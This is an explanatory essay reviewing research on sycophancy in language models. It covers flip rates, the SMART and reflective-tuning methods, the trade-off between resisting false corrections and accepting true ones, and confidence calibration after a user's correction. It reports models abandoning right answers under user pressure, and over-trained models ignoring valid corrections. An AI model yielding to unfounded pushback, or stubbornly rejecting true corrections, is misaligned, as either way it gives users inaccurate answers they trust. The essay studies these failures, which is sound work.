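A correction can be true or false, and the model's answer can be right or wrong, which gives four cases. A message that only says "that's wrong" tests two of them, because it is false when the answer is right and true when the answer is wrong. A user who replaces one wrong answer with another adds the case where both the correction and the answer are wrong. The remaining case, a true correction when the answer is right, needs a correction to the premise. For example, a user may correctly point out that a log line came from another machine, but the service may still have the memory leak that the model diagnosed from it. Experiments on training against sycophancy generally leave this case out,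 because they challenge the model's answer rather than its premise.

### What a flip rate hides

Many studies report a flip rate, the share of answers a model changes after a challenge. Suppose two models each answer 200 yes-or-no questions and get 100 right, and a user then disputes every answer. One model changes 10 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and the other changes 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Both have a flip rate of 25%, but the first model's accuracy rises from 50% to 65% while the second's falls to 35%.

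Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found this kind of difference between two Claude models. They replayed short conversations in which a model answered a question, a user added one line, and the model answered again. In a control, they deleted the user's line to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway.

Some questions were about whether a number would be above a threshold after a simple program ran for several rounds. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up its wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than its right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up its right answers 16.5 points more often than its wrong ones.

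Sonnet did better because it redid the calculation. In the control, only 15% of its replies showed any working, but 70% to 91% did after four of the six polite challenges, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. When Haiku showed no working after the user's fairly confident statement, it changed its answer 98% of the time.

Flip rates also depend on the kind of challenge. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini's flip rate rose by 38 points above the control when the user stated the opposite opinion, but by only 5 points when the user mildly questioned the answer. For Haiku, the increases were 13 and 22 points. If a benchmark used only one of these challenges, its ranking of the two models could depend on which challenge it used. Huang and Zhang recorded answers but not confidence, so their results don't show whether a model that kept its answer became less sure of it.

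### SMART

In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) present SMART, a training method meant to make models selective about which corrections they accept by improving how they reason about a challenge. They designed it for cases where the user questions a right answer and cases where the user's question already contains a wrong suggestion.

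The method first collects examples of reasoning. The model starts from the question and the user's message and writes its reasoning one step at a time, while a search program explores several ways to continue. At each point, the program takes the most probable next tokens until their probabilities add up to 90%, then has the model complete a step from each one. The program therefore tries more continuations when the model is less confident.

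The program then scores every step by how much it reduces the model's uncertainty about the answer. It measures uncertainty as entropy, H, which is zero when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely:

reward for a step = H before the step − H after the step

If a step takes the model from 50% on each of two answers to 90% on one, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the reward is 0.53. A finished chain of reasoning earns one more point if its final answer is right. In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains the model to produce chains with a high total reward.

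Beigi and colleagues also checked whether the training made models reject true corrections. They took 1,000 questions that the models had first answered wrongly and added a message in which the user suggested the right answer but said they were not sure. For each method, the table shows the share of these corrections that the model accepted and its accuracy when the question contained a false suggestion.

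| Method | Right despite a false suggestion (Mistral 7B / Qwen2.5 7B) | True corrections accepted (Mistral 7B / Qwen2.5 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 9.3% / 7.5% | 60.9% / 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 23.8% / 21.6% | 27.4% / 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers only | 31.4% / 37.0% | 35.9% / 50.2% |
| SMART | 42.6% / 50.3% | 64.8% / 79.6% |

The fine-tuned models had learned from examples of disagreeing with users who were wrong. They resisted false suggestions better than models with only a step-by-step prompt, but they accepted far fewer true corrections. SMART did better on both measures. Llama 2 7B, the third model, showed nearly the same pattern, but it accepted slightly more true corrections with the step-by-step prompt (75.2%) than with SMART (72.1%).

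The comparison has no acceptance rate for untrained models without a special prompt, so it doesn't show exactly how much the fine-tuning reduced openness to correction. An acceptance rate of 100% isn't necessarily the right target either, since a user who admits to being unsure provides only weak evidence.

SMART's benefits also depended partly on how the user worded the objection. After training, Llama 2's accuracy stayed at 51.6% when the user wrote the usual "I don't think that's right, are you sure", but was only 38.9% with a reworded objection. That was still more than twice the 16.7% accuracy of the model trained only on final answers. All three models are small and old by late 2026 standards.

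### Stubborn image models

The most extreme stubbornness appears in models that answer questions about pictures. In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two such models on conversations in which the user said something misleading and the model gave the right answer anyway. They then measured how often each model gave up a right answer when the user wrongly disagreed (the sycophancy rate) and how often it fixed a wrong answer when the user correctly disagreed (the correction rate).

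| Model | Version | Sycophancy rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Untrained | 13.00% | 34.39% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Fine-tuned | 0.55% | 6.18% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Reflective tuning | 3.47% | 28.86% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Untrained | 19.34% | 41.73% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 0.55% | 2.17% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Reflective tuning | 6.61% | 25.2% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated sycophancy, but it also made the models ignore most valid corrections, because every user who offered an opinion in the training conversations was wrong. Even an ideal reasoner would learn from such data to disregard users' opinions.

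The proposed fix, Sycophantic Reflective Tuning, trains the model to write its reply in three stages. It describes the picture, considers whether the user's remark is misleading or corrective, and then answers. The training examples include both kinds of remark. When Pi and colleagues left out the second stage, Qwen2-VL's correction rate dropped from 28.86% to 10.22%, so describing the picture alone wasn't enough. Asking the model to follow the three stages without this training raised its correction rate to 60.04% but also raised its sycophancy rate to 35.10%.

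Which version is best depends on how often users are right. Suppose Qwen2-VL gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and users dispute all of them. At the rates in the table, the untrained model would lose 104 right answers and fix 69 wrong ones. The fine-tuned model would lose 4 and fix 12. Reflective tuning would lose 28 and fix 58, which is the largest net gain. But if users objected only when the model was wrong, the untrained model would do best, because it fixes the most errors. A programmer who has just checked which machine a log line came from is much closer to a user who objects only when the model is wrong than to one who disputes every answer.

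### Whether the trade-off can be avoided

Several studies suggest that models have a general readiness to change their answers, and that training raises or lowers it. Shapira and colleagues found that models that adopted more false claims from users also adopted more true ones. The correlation was 0.90 among open models, including versions with instructions or changes to their internal activity meant to reduce sycophancy.

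In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that yielding to unsupported pressure and accepting real evidence relied on overlapping neurons and attention heads. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence often still sacrificed one of those goals. Adjusting the models' internal activity to separate the two behaviors brought modest improvements that varied by model.

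Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, compared six ways to stop models from following a group's wrong answer. On all three datasets, the methods that made models more resistant to wrong answers also made them less receptive to right ones. Models conformed most on questions where they could not check the answer for themselves. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that a system needs such a check more than another instruction to stand firm.

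Lee argues that the trade-off arises partly because the replies in many tests are short. When small models had little room to write, a single tendency governed both how well they resisted pressure and how willing they were to correct errors. When they had room to reason, the two were no longer linked. Telling Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect on its short replies. Sonnet's behavior on the arithmetic questions fits this explanation, since it became selective by recalculating.

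A model can check a sum by recalculating it, but it can't work out by reasoning alone which machine produced a log line. It has to trust the programmer or look at the log with a tool. Reasoning is more useful after the model has accepted the correction, when it needs to work out what the remaining evidence supports.

A small model may follow a user's claim even when evidence in the conversation contradicts it. *Knowledge After Collapse* tested three small models on 115 questions after pressure had led them to adopt a false answer. When the user then gave the right answer without any evidence, the models answered correctly in 108 cases. When the user made a false claim but included a verified passage that contradicted it, they answered correctly in only 24. Their acceptance of true corrections therefore doesn't show that they had checked them.

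A model could also defend the answers it is confident in and give up the others more easily. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, scored this pattern from −1 (the reverse) to +1 (perfectly consistent). GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. On one set of difficult science questions, Gemini scored −0.17, so it tended to defend the answers it was less sure of. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to hold on to its confident beliefs and be flexible about the rest raised its score from 0.59 to 0.75 when confidence was estimated from repeated samples. The score reflects only the order in which a model gives up its answers, so a model could get +1 without its confidence ever changing by the right amount.

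### Easier to mislead than to correct

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, June 2026) compared how readily models abandon right answers and fix wrong ones. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, saw answers from six invented peers, and answered again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the share of right answers that models abandoned rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six gave the right answer, the share of wrong answers that models fixed rose only from 32.7% to 51.5%.

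This comparison exaggerates the difference. Three peers already supported the right answer in the baseline, so unanimous agreement only doubled its support, while a wrong option went from at most one supporter to six. The questions a model gets wrong are also likely to be harder for it. In the unanimous cases alone, the gap is 62.9% to 51.5%, and Qwen2.5 7B reversed it, following the group to a right answer 98.2% of the time and to a wrong one 95.5% of the time.

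Models that changed their answers usually stated almost as much confidence as before. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average confidence fell by 0.46 points when they followed unanimous peers to a wrong answer and by 0.45 when they followed them to a right one. A user could not have told from the drop whether the new answer was right.

Confidence fell much further, by 2.93 points on average, when all six peers said they were unsure. The models changed only 25.3% of their answers in that condition, fewer than when the peers committed to answers. An undercutting correction should likewise lower a model's confidence without leading it to a new answer. But the peers' doubts were at most a sign that the question was hard, so a drop that large may not have been justified.

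When Qu and colleagues asked the models to reflect on the conversation before giving a final answer, the models became more resistant to both wrong and right corrections. The share of right answers they abandoned when their peers all gave a wrong one fell from 63.9% to 41.2%, but the share of wrong answers they fixed when their peers all gave the right one also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%. The models had mostly gone back to their first answers.

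### Asking again in a fresh conversation

Starting a new conversation removes the pressure that misled a model. In one test in *Knowledge After Collapse*, Llama 3.2 3B answered 46 questions correctly, then accepted false answers to them. When asked again, it answered 16 correctly with the whole conversation in its context and 41 in a new conversation.

The paper turned this into an automatic policy. Whenever a model changed its answer, the system asked the same model the original question and a reworded version in separate new conversations. If the two answers matched, the system gave that answer to the user; otherwise it gave none.

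In tests on two small models, the policy reduced persistent false answers from 2 of 200 to 0. But on another 200 items, where the user made a genuine correction, right answers fell from 163 to 0. The new conversations left out the user's correction along with the misleading messages, so the models could only answer as they had without it.

The programmer could avoid this problem by including the memory chart in the new conversation and leaving out the log line. To do the same, an automatic system would have to work out which statements the user had withdrawn and which were still valid.

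### Withdrawing an error without being told

In the message about the log, the programmer doesn't say that the diagnosis has lost its support, so the model has to notice this itself. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested a simpler version of this skill, in which no user corrects anything. For example, they asked models to name a politician born in New York City. If a model wrote "Hillary Clinton" but correctly gave her birthplace when asked separately, it had the knowledge to recognize its error. They then let the model continue writing after the wrong name to see whether it would take the answer back.

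The models seldom withdrew these wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B withdrew 26% of them, Qwen2.5 7B 11% and Olmo 2 7B 13%. On questions about the children of celebrities' parents, the figures were 15%, 3% and 2%. When a model did withdraw an answer, the answer was usually wrong. Yang and Jia excluded reasoning models, which often stop partway through a response to correct an error.

Part of the problem was that Llama usually stopped right after the name. When the researchers added the word "is", Llama had to continue the sentence, and it withdrew 57% of its errors about birthplaces and professions. A classifier trained on the models' hidden states suggests another cause. The classifier often scored wrong answers as true at the moment the model gave them, even though the model could identify the error in a separate conversation.

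Fine-tuning helped considerably. The researchers trained Llama to continue right answers with "is the correct answer" and wrong ones with "is not the correct answer". After training, it withdrew 85% of its errors on the first set of questions. Of all the answers it withdrew, 78% were wrong, down from 90% before training. Because the training included both right and wrong answers, the model couldn't succeed by always defending its answer or always withdrawing it. Training against sycophancy could similarly include both true and false corrections.

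### What developers ask for

Developers already publish norms that call for a model's confidence to follow the evidence. In its constitution, which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values that include honesty and transparency. In earlier versions, OpenAI told models to express uncertainty when it mattered to the user and not to change facts to suit the user's opinion.

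Developers' tests cover only part of this. A model could do well on Anthropic's tests of excessive agreement and factual knowledge and still tell the programmer it is 90% confident that an expired certificate is the cause. Calibration figures, which developers rarely publish, would reveal this only if they covered answers given after a correction.

### Rewarding the right drop in confidence

SMART's reward could discourage the drop in confidence that a premise correction requires. Before rescaling, its step rewards add up to the total fall in entropy from the start to the end of the reasoning. When the programmer withdraws the log line, the probability of a memory leak should fall from 78% to 40%, with the rest shared among the other causes. This raises entropy from 1.05 to 1.85 bits, so reasoning that reached the right probabilities would earn −0.79. Reasoning that jumped to 90% confidence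 in an expired certificate would earn at least +0.43. The extra point for a right final answer might not make up the difference, since the leak is the real cause in only 40% of such cases. Rewarding certainty makes more sense for SMART's own training questions, which have known answers.

The other methods don't reward the right drop in confidence either. Fine-tuning and reflective tuning teach a model which answer to give. The BeliefTrack training included corrected evidence, but it rewarded the model for listing the remaining hypotheses, not for assigning them probabilities. *BASIL* and Bayesian teaching train models toward Bayesian updates, but only when evidence is added. MTCal improves confidence figures after a challenge but leaves the language model itself unchanged.

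A developer could use the Brier score to reward the right drop in confidence. Suppose the leak is the real cause in 40% of cases like the programmer's. A model that states 40% after the correction will average a score of 0.24, where lower is better. If it stays at 78%, it will average 0.38, and if it drops to 5%, it will average 0.36. A reward for naming the most likely cause would be the same at 40% and 78%, because the model would name the leak in both cases.

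Over many cases, the model would get the highest reward by stating confidence that matched how often its answers were right, so no one would need to calculate the ideal drop for each conversation. The training cases, like those for MTCal, would have to include withdrawn premises. The original diagnosis would have to be right in some of these cases, or the model would learn to abandon its answer whenever a premise was withdrawn.
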